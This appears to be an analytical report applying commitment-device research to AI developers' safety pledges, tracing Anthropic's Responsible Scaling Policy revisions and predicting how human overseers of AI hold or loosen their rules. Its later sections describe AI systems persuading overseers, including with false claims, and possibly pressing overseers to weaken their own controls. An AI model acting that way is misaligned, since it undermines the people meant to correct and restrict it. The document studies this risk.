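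A rule can also cover the substitute. Laibson notes that American law treats borrowing against some retirement accounts as an early withdrawal, with the same penalty. The Army's pension plan, by contrast, let members take loans from their own balances. A wider rule does more harm in an emergency, because it also blocks people who need the money for good reasons. The estimates by Kovacs and Moran imply that access to the money is worth a good deal, though less than the commitment it weakens.

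Even a broad rule fails if the person it binds can choose a friendly referee or prepare for a test she knows is coming. The surprise test in the Philippines and the automatic records of the data-entry workers dealt with this by giving participants no control over when they were checked or how the result was judged.

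## Safety commitments made by AI developers

An AI developer that promises to pause, or to add safeguards, once its models reach a certain capability is trying to bind its later decisions. The promise is easy to keep until a model reaches that capability. After that, keeping it may mean holding back a product while rivals sell theirs. The company's leaders can foresee this temptation, as a sophisticated saver can foresee the temptation to spend, but theirs comes from competitors and investors as well as from impatience.

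An AI developer's safety promise is only partly a commitment device by the strict definition, because it also has a strategic purpose. Anthropic (2026) gave both kinds of reason when it looked back on its Responsible Scaling Policy. It wanted an "internal forcing function" that would make staff treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model. It also wanted other companies to copy the policy and governments to draw on it for laws. A company can get much of that influence by announcing a promise, whether or not it later keeps it.

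The pledges in the table are all soft commitments, so a developer that breaks one mainly risks losing the trust of its staff, customers or regulators.

| Pledge | Rule | Key-holder | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 to February 2026 | Don't train or release a model beyond a capability threshold without matching safeguards | Anthropic's board | Mostly Anthropic |
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | Keep current safeguards, publish risk reports and pursue public goals; delay models only in certain competitive situations | Anthropic's board | Anthropic, with outside reviewers in some cases |
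| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Add safeguards before releasing a model with a dangerous capability | OpenAI's leadership | Mostly OpenAI |
| White House commitments, 2023–24 | Eight promises, such as testing models before release | Each company, in practice | Nobody |

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. The policy paired levels of capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 covered more dangerous models, such as those that could help people make biological weapons, and required stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined and hoped to specify them later.

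Anthropic's central promise, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet the required safety level. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund from the AI governance institute GovAI, describes the one narrow exception. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe.

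Oliver Habryka, a critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast. But Anthropic, unlike Odysseus, could release itself, because its own board could change the policy.

### Who could change it, and at what cost

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves the changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, but the policy does not give the Trust a veto.

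According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of its application to sell shares to the public, the Trust can generally elect and remove the directors who will make up a majority of the board. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from an earlier draft of the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

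Anthropic faces few formal requirements when it amends the policy. It has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record what changed. It amended the policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Any other deterrent depends on whether outsiders notice the change and object to it.

### Changes shortly before a requirement applied

Anthropic checked its compliance with the original policy before the first major revision, in October 2024, and its public log of changes lists four shortfalls (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced some test tasks without amending the policy, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and failed to design one set of tests with the required safety margin. It judged that none of these added much risk. It responded to three of them by changing or clarifying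 the rule, for instance by doubling the interval between tests to six months, and to the missing techniques only by tracking compliance better.

The longer interval may well have been an improvement, since Anthropic found that testing every three months led to rushed work. Other changes in this version loosened the policy's requirements. A model able to copy itself and operate independently would now prompt further tests instead of automatically triggering stronger safeguards. Anthropic also widened the emergency exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic would acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

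Two further changes came just before ASL-3 first applied. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each new level by the time it built models at the level below. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had cited this promise when defending the policy against critics. The company dropped the promise on 31 March 2025, saying that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels. At the same time, it set out which capabilities would call for more than ASL-3.

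On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which covers theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make a trained model work). Of the possible thieves, the earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

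Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that large numbers of people were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a public model than by using a stolen one. This reasoning may be sound, and Anthropic could have made the same argument a year earlier. But a company struggling to meet the old standard would also have had reason to make the change when Anthropic did. The timing makes it hard for outsiders to tell a justified revision from a lapse, and the record shows that Anthropic met the standard in force on the day.

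Most of the ASL-3 commitment held. Anthropic built classifiers (programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers) to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It turned these safeguards on before it was certain the model needed them, and has kept them on since. Anthropic credits the policy for this work. That is some evidence of self-binding, although the company might have built some of the same protections anyway.

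### Dropping the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises unilaterally to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections, but stronger measures, such as security that could withstand most state hackers, became recommendations for the industry.

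Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company could leave the world less safe. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

Competition was not new, however, so it can't explain the change by itself. In 2023, Anthropic hoped governments would be helping by the time its hardest requirements applied. By 2026, it thought US politics had moved from safety towards competitiveness. It also doubted that any company could meet the highest security standard alone, citing a report in which the research organisation RAND called that standard "currently not possible".

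The thresholds had also proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the trial's results were ambiguous too. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

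Ambiguity is a particular problem when the developer does the measuring. Williams and Freund report another argument for the change, that the threat of a costly pause gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold. People who report on themselves under a penalty contract have the same incentive not to report a failure.

Anthropic was already close to one of the old thresholds, for a model that could do all the work of a junior researcher at the company. On 10 February, it said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it but that ruling this out was becoming harder. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and the obligation. Anthropic still addressed the subject, because it had already begun to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by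 its models.

In place of the general pause, Anthropic promised to delay models in two situations. The first is when it is about to build a model that can greatly speed up AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when every competitor with such a model can show that the danger is contained, in which case the delay lasts until Anthropic's own protections are as good. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

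Anthropic must now also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models that it uses only internally, and explain why it thinks the models' benefits justify their risks. Outsiders must review a report if it covers a model past the AI research threshold and omits information a reader would need to judge the risk. A separate roadmap sets public safety goals, which Anthropic describes as non-binding.

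### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Mowshowitz argues that it did. People had relied on the policy when deciding whether to support Anthropic or work there, and staff had dismissed doubts about it. When a critic complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Hubinger replied that they were very clear and that the critic couldn't have read the policy. Hubinger maintains that he was describing what the conditions were, and never said that they wouldn't change.

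Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy, and it followed its procedure for doing so. Whether it broke a promise therefore depends partly on whether it had promised to pause or only to follow whatever policy was in force. Many people understood the policy as a promise to pause, and a promise only to follow the current policy could hardly bind anyone.

Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to pause just because it had promised to. Habryka thinks the company was right to abandon an unworkable policy but should still be held accountable for having made the promise. Mowshowitz also credits it for announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, says the company misjudged how governments and other developers would behave. He says the new commitments still have some force because outsiders can check more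 of them.

Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive. They think dropping the pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning and might have led governments to act, whereas a report that admits to unacceptable risk and then justifies releasing the model would attract less attention. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

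But they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. Keeping the promise and then using the exception for rivals would have given the company a reason to play down how much risk it was adding. They prefer that it be honest about its constraints, and they value the new reports, though Anthropic still sets its own goals and largely judges its own progress. This is a reasonable defence of changing the policy in February 2026, but it doesn't justify having let people believe earlier that the promise was firmer than it was.

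### The later versions of 2026

Some of the next four revisions made the policy stricter. Version 3.2, in April, let the Trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report and required that the Trust approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4, in July, required Anthropic to disclose when it had removed material from a public report, but it also required that only at least 200 employees see the full text, rather than all staff with ordinary clearance.

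Anthropic twice revised its threshold for AI-accelerated research. In version 3.0, the threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In version 3.1, in April, Anthropic specified that the pace of AI progress must double, rather than the productivity of researchers. This is harder to meet, because doubling researchers' output needn't double progress. If models normally become nine times better in a year by some measure of computing power and efficiency, they would have to become 81 times better in a year. In July, Anthropic added that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

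Anthropic said both changes brought the wording closer to its intended meaning, the start of rapid self-improvement by AI. The second version took effect on July 8, a week before the date used for the next risk assessment. The company published that assessment, as promised, in its *Risk Report* (2026) and gave a private version to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, although it had not declared the threshold crossed.

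METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, when crossing the threshold required a factor of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. When a rule depends on a difference this small, whoever measures it has a lot of discretion.

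Anthropic also met some of its public goals. By April, it had launched its planned research projects on unusually strong security. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards in October, nearly three months before the target date. The company set these goals and graded the results itself.

### What happened when Anthropic met the threshold

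On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in its amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. The policy allows this because Anthropic can "observe or expect" the doubling. Zinner points out that waiting for observed results could mean acting too late, but also that Anthropic withheld much of the forecasting evidence readers would need to check its judgement.

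Anthropic's 2023 approach called for a pause if a threshold was crossed without adequate safeguards, but its current policy calls for the company to carry out its own plans. Those plans are to keep central records of its AI development and search them for signs of sabotage or theft, examine its models for harmful tendencies, work on security and improve its tests of safeguards. Some of this was already under way or finished. The outside review of Risk Reports is a firmer duty, but it applies to models that cross the threshold, and Anthropic said it didn't think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed it. It is therefore unclear whether a review becomes compulsory straight away when the threshold is met only by expectation.

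Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the risks of AI depend partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong.

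The plan for this threshold doesn't call for such a pause. Unless Anthropic concluded that one of its two competitive situations applied, it paused at its own discretion, a freedom it had spelled out in version 3.1. The pause therefore shows that a developer may accept a cost for safety without a binding promise, and is evidence against the view that Anthropic would never hold back alone. Mowshowitz said in April that he would admit he was wrong if the company paused for an extended period at significant cost. Five days after the announcement, it is too early to judge the pause's length or cost. A company can also pause general release while still training models or using them in its own research, which is the activity this threshold concerns. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the current policy on 2 December.

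### OpenAI's exception for reckless rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

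This clause resembles the hospital-bill exception in SEED, the locked savings account, because OpenAI named the circumstance in advance. But a saver had to show the bill to a bank, while OpenAI decides for itself whether its conditions hold. Two of those conditions become easier to meet as the rival's behaviour gets worse, because one more source of a dangerous capability adds less risk when the capability is already widely available, and it takes little to be more careful than a very careless rival. If several developers have such a clause, the least careful one can lower the standard for the others.

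Anthropic also promises in its current policy that if a rival adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model in the meantime.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Nine others had joined by July 2024. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting unreleased model weights and helping people recognise AI-generated content. No one was assigned to check compliance, and there was no penalty for breaking a commitment.

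Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the disclosures of all 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores differ from the follow-through rates for savings accounts or smoking contracts because a company could get partial credit and the researchers had to decide what vague promises required. They also measure only what companies made public. A company that scored zero on security may have done nothing, or may have kept its defences secret from potential thieves, but in either case outsiders couldn't confirm that it had kept its promise. The study can't show how much of the good behaviour was due to the commitments,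 since companies had commercial reasons to do some of these things anyway.

### What the law now backs

Governments have made parts of these voluntary policies compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act also draw on the companies' frameworks. Williams and Freund find that Anthropic's Risk Reports broadly contain the information that California and the EU's code of practice for AI developers call for.

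California's law turns a soft commitment into a harder one by adding a penalty and an outside enforcer. But the developer still writes the framework and can revise it if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change. The law doesn't set a capability at which a company must pause. Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, so its Responsible Scaling Policy can include goals and plans that no regulator enforces.

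Under securities law, a company selling shares can be liable for materially false statements in its filing, so Anthropic had a legal reason to be accurate when it told investors that it had met the threshold. That liability doesn't oblige the company to adopt any particular safeguard in response.

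## What the evidence predicts for people who oversee AI

An overseer is a person or body, including a developer's own leadership, with authority to approve, restrict or stop an AI system. Suppose the head of safety at a software company is responsible for a rule that its AI system may run code only in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. She expects people to press her to relax the rule near a deadline, and she knows the AI system may supply some of their arguments. So she resolves not to relax it, whatever case anyone makes later.

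Her resolution is a soft commitment, but it would be a hard one if she lost a bonus for relaxing the rule. Nobody seems to have run a field trial offering overseers either kind, so the five predictions below extrapolate from field evidence on savers, borrowers, smokers and gym members.

### Few overseers will accept a costly commitment

Few people accept contracts that put their own money at risk. Take-up has averaged about 22%, and it was 11% among Filipino smokers. Low take-up is one of the better-supported findings in this field because it recurs across countries and products. People who oversee AI will probably be just as reluctant. The AI developers' voluntary pledges are consistent with this, since none included a material penalty.

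There is less evidence on whether the overseers who volunteer for a commitment device will be the ones who need it. The link between present bias and acceptance ran in opposite directions in the grocery and work-effort experiments, and was weak or absent in most others. Willingness to accept a device therefore looks like a poor guide to who needs one, but we can't conclude that the overseers who need one most will refuse.

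An overseer's colleagues may judge better than she can whether she needs a commitment device. An article in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, describes experiments in which people predicted their peers' conduct more accurately than their own, which they judged far too favourably. In one class, 90% of the students eligible to vote in a presidential election said they would.

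The prediction about take-up would be wrong if several developers, without being legally required to, put up money that they would lose if they loosened a safeguard. The prediction about need would be wrong if the overseers who gave way most often in test exercises were also the most eager to bind themselves.

### Penalties that overseers choose will tend to be too weak

Most clients in John's trial of an instalment account chose the lowest penalty the bank allowed, and more than half defaulted. This is moderate evidence at best, because it comes from one small trial and some clients may have had good reason to choose the minimum. A weak penalty can still help, as the Stockholm gym contracts raised attendance even though most people missed their goals.

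The penalty for an overseer who changes her own rule is usually the embarrassment of explaining the change to staff or the public. That may seem like a strong deterrent when she writes the rule but a much weaker one when a profitable launch depends on relaxing it. A persuasive argument for the change also reduces the embarrassment, because it gives her a respectable explanation. Losing a fixed sum of money would hurt as much however good her reasons sounded.

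One could test this by comparing overseers who set their own penalties with overseers whose penalties an outsider set, when the rules are equally hard to keep. If both groups kept their rules about as often, the prediction would be wrong.

### Revisions will cluster just before a rule applies

The Malawian farmers moved more money to the earlier payment date when it was less than a week away. Because the visits were randomly timed, this is good evidence that the closeness of the date itself matters, but it comes from a single experiment.

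Anthropic loosened parts of its Responsible Scaling Policy shortly before they would have applied, which fits the prediction but is a weak test of it. The company often amended the policy and often released models, so some amendments would have come just before a release by chance. People also read a rule most carefully just before they have to follow it, so that is when they would find and correct honest mistakes too.

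The direction of the changes is therefore more informative than their timing alone. If temptation influences the revisions, those that loosen a rule should cluster just before it applies more than those that tighten it. The prediction would be wrong if both kinds clustered equally, or if neither did. A fair test would need someone to record, before looking at the revisions, when each rule is due to apply.

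### Rules that rest on inertia will erode at transitions

American pension defaults raise saving while workers stay in their jobs, but part of the gain disappears when they leave. This evidence is strong for pensions because it covers nine companies. Part of the effect won't carry over to AI, because workers who leave a job can withdraw the money, and people who oversee AI have no equivalent way out.

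The sandbox rule could still lapse in a similar way. Suppose it survives mainly because nobody has got round to changing a setting in one product. If the company replaces that product and the new team doesn't copy the setting across, the safeguard disappears. A new head of safety would also inherit a resolution she never made and may not know the reasons for.

If the company built the sandbox into every new product by default, inertia would keep it in place rather than let it lapse. The prediction therefore applies only to safeguards that someone has to renew. An audit could test the prediction by comparing how often these safeguards survive a change of staff or product with how often they survive a similar period without one. Equal survival rates would be evidence against the prediction.

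### People will keep narrow rules and get around them

An engineer who wants to test the AI system's code on a live website could copy the code to her own laptop and run it there without breaking the rule that the system must stay in its sandbox. Similarly, a developer that promises not to release a model may still use it internally.

People seem to offset more of a rule's effect when they have an easy substitute. Credit-card customers completely undid the effect of larger automatic payments, while British workers offset only about half of their own extra pension contributions. Copying code to a laptop takes a minute, so the sandbox rule is closer to the credit-card case. The prediction is much weaker for rules whose substitutes are slow or expensive.

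This prediction would be wrong if a narrow rule reduced total risky activity by about as much as it reduced the activity it covers. A company could at least partly check this by logging where its AI system's code runs.

### When the argument for change may be sound

Savers usually know in advance what will tempt them, and a saver who wants to skip a deposit has learned nothing new about saving. But a person overseeing an AI may hear an argument she hadn't considered, and it may be right. Whether she should bind herself therefore depends on how well she can tell sound arguments from unsound ones.

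Suppose half of the cases for relaxing the sandbox rule are sound. Relaxing it gains 1 unit if the case is sound and costs 5 if it isn't. The head of safety accepts 90% of the sound cases and 30% of the unsound ones, so leaving her free to decide is worth, on average,

0.5 × 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 × 5 = −0.30

per case. If she never relaxes the rule, she gets 0, so binding herself is better. But if she believes that she would accept only 10% of the unsound cases, she expects to gain 0.20 by staying free, and she sees no reason to bind herself. She resembles the partially naive saver, except that she overestimates her judgement rather than her patience.

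More generally, let *p* be the share of cases that are sound, *r* and *q* the shares of sound and unsound cases that she would accept, *G* the gain from a justified change and *L* the loss from a mistaken one. A rule that she can't relax is better than leaving her free when

(1 − *p*)*qL* > *prG*

With the numbers above, *q* has to be above 18%. She probably doesn't know her own *q*, and the evidence suggests that people tend to underestimate theirs.

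### How well people judge their own persuadability

In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (2002), Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues taught people to recognise advertisements that appealed to authority illegitimately. The training made such advertisements less persuasive, and it worked best when the researchers first showed participants their own vulnerability. Knowing about a trick seems to help less if people assume it works only on others.

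This false confidence could come from underestimating one's own gullibility or overestimating other people's. In *Right about others, wrong about ourselves?*, Douglas and Sutton (2004) tested both explanations by comparing how much people thought attitudes had changed with how much they actually had. In three studies, people underestimated changes in their own attitudes but didn't overestimate changes in other people's.

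Some evidence suggests that people make the same error with AI. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people AI summaries and customer reviews of products such as a camera and a dog leash. Participants ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it influenced their opinions more than the reviews did in about 27% to 28%. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and people can be influenced by a source they don't find helpful, so the gap may overstate how badly participants judged themselves.

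Questionnaires don't identify persuadable people well either. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that a score one standard deviation higher on a standard scale of susceptibility to persuasion went with only a 3.9-point higher chance of giving way to an AI system. People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly but were no better at resisting the AI system. But *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Eder et al., 2026) found that people with more self-rated expertise were swayed less. Expertise may help in some tasks, but an overseer can't rely on it.

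Eder et al. also found that people noticed when an AI system had tailored its argument to them but still changed their rankings. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), an experiment with manipulative AI conversations, participants who trusted AI more complied more often and reported less awareness of the manipulation. The correlations were modest, but they suggest that the people most at risk may be the least likely to report a problem.

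Results on warnings conflict. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short general warning before the conversation made people harder to persuade. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on an AI system that told users they were in the right. More detailed labels changed what people thought of the system, but none of the labels reliably reduced its effect on them. Perhaps people find it easier to resist an AI system that tries to change their minds than one that agrees with them. If so, a warning may help an overseer when the AI system argues against her rule, but not when it praises her for being flexible.

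### How far AI systems change people's minds

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI and human persuaders. Across 18,978 text conversations, mostly about British policy issues, AI systems moved people's opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

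Most of the advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote almost 300 words per reply and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited one system to human-length messages at human speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the debaters, who had received coaching by then. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell whether their partner had made things up.

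The effects faded, and five to ten months later the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is some reason to make an overseer wait before relaxing a rule, though the study can't show how much of the effect would disappear in a week.

Jones and colleagues tested a problem closer to an overseer's, because their questions had right answers. Participants answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them, for up to five minutes each, with an AI system instructed to argue for a particular answer. When participants were confident and learned the correct answer after each conversation, a system that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time on the last question, compared with 67% for one that had always been right. Without that feedback, the system that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and the one that had always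 been right 38%, a difference that could be due to chance.

A good record can also mislead people. In a later experiment with feedback, a system that had been right on all four previous questions persuaded people on the fifth 90% of the time, although its fifth answer was as likely to be wrong as right. A system that had been right on only two persuaded them 55% of the time. An overseer's AI system will usually have been right many times before it argues for a bad change.

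Jones and colleagues pooled conversations in which an AI system's record couldn't favour true answers over false ones. The systems persuaded people who disagreed with them 81% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 71% of the time when arguing for the wrong one. An overseer who judged no better than this, and heard equal numbers of sound and unsound cases, should refuse them all if a mistaken change does more than about 1.14 times (81/71) as much harm as a justified change does good. The gap was wider among people who started out confident, at an estimated 17 points for those 90% sure of their answer.

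This calculation is probably too pessimistic about real overseers. The participants had little at stake and only a few minutes to think, whereas overseers can run tests, consult colleagues and return to the question the next day. Overseers may still engage less critically with a machine than with a colleague. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which an AI wrote all the replies but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade a machine.

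Laboratory results may also be a poor guide to AI's influence elsewhere. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of such strong persuasion in the real world, and Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks that current systems probably don't out-persuade professionals outside the lab. Attention is probably one barrier, because few voters will spend 15 minutes debating policy with a chatbot unless someone pays them. This barrier protects overseers much less, since reading what an AI system writes is part of their job.

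Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons people can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. An overseer who changes her mind after inspecting good reasons hasn't failed. But the same conversation can contain both persuasion and manipulation, and the participants in Hackenburg's experiments were poor at spotting the false parts.

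### Other differences between overseers and savers

Overseers work within organisations, where several people may have to approve a change to a commitment. This should prevent some hasty decisions and so reduce the number of revisions, but it helps less when everyone involved faces the same deadline and has the same employer. Organisations also outlast the people who make their promises, so commitments are more likely to erode when those people are replaced.

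Competition pushes developers to make fewer commitments that could hurt their business and to loosen the ones they have. A developer that keeps a safeguard may lose customers to one that doesn't, whereas a saver loses nothing when her neighbour spends. Competition doesn't always have this effect, as Anthropic's pause in general releases shows. A developer may accept a commitment more readily if its rivals accept the same one.

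Much of the harm from a mistaken change may fall on people outside the company. Suppose the head of safety in the earlier example bears only a fifth of the loss, so that she loses 1 unit from an unsound change instead of 5. She then expects to gain 0.30 per case by staying free, even if she knows she will accept 30% of the unsound cases, so self-knowledge alone won't make her want to be bound. This strengthens the predictions that overseers will avoid costly commitments and choose weak penalties, and it is a reason for outsiders to set the terms.

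The Indian data-entry workers learned at the end of each day whether a target suited them. An overseer may decide only a few serious cases in her career and never learn whether she was right. Her overconfidence could therefore last much longer than theirs did, and so could any penalty that is too weak. Tests with known answers might provide some of the missing feedback if she takes them as seriously as real decisions.

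Unlike a savings account, an AI system may also look for a way out of its restrictions. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) examines how AI systems might persuade overseers to weaken their own controls. The eight experts surveyed for the paper disagreed about which situations are riskiest. Persistence alone could be a problem. If an overseer rejects 95% of unsound cases and her decisions are independent, she has a 64% chance of accepting at least one in 20. Circumvention and revision are therefore more likely than the evidence from savers suggests, which strengthens the case for limiting how often anyone can reopen a question.

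### The case for keeping rules open to argument

Someone who resolves to ignore every argument for relaxing a rule will also keep bad rules. The sandbox rule may have been a mistake from the start, or it may be leading engineers to copy code to less secure machines, so that relaxing it could make the company safer. If nine out of ten arguments for relaxing it are sound, the head of safety gains 0.66 per argument by not binding herself, even though she accepts 30% of the unsound ones. Early in the development of a technology, nobody knows what share of the arguments will be sound.

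*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how the United States could guarantee limits on its AI systems, raises the same worry on a much larger scale. A technique that could keep AI systems' behavior unchanged indefinitely might also lock in poorly chosen or malicious principles. One company's sandbox rule is far easier to undo, but the argument for caution still applies.

Strictness can also discourage people from adopting a safeguard. Ugandan pupils saved less when they could spend the money only on school supplies. A company that can never relax a rule may write a narrower one, or wait until it is certain the rule is necessary.

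A flexible rule may also be more honest. If the head of safety thinks she has a fair chance of changing the rule, she shouldn't tell her staff that she never will. Part of the complaint against Anthropic was that people had understood its policy to be firmer than it was. When a rule openly allows revision, people have a better idea of what to expect, though they can rely on it less.

But an overseer who stays open to every argument has no protection when her judgement is at its worst. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) uses Odysseus to argue that a system should allow revision in general but refuse it when the future reviser is "predictably captured by the environment". This distinction is sensible but hard for an overseer to apply to herself, because being convinced by a bad argument feels much the same as being convinced by a good one. She would have to rely on warning signs she had named in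 advance, such as a launch within the next month or an argument that the AI system itself wrote.

She could also require a second person to agree. If a colleague judges as well as she does and makes mistakes independently of hers, they will both accept 81% of the sound cases and 9% of the unsound ones. With the original numbers, where half of the cases are sound, requiring both to agree averages 0.18 per case, compared with 0 for a rule that nobody can relax and −0.30 for leaving the decision to her alone. But if the AI system misleads both of them in the same way, the second opinion adds nothing and the average returns to −0.30.
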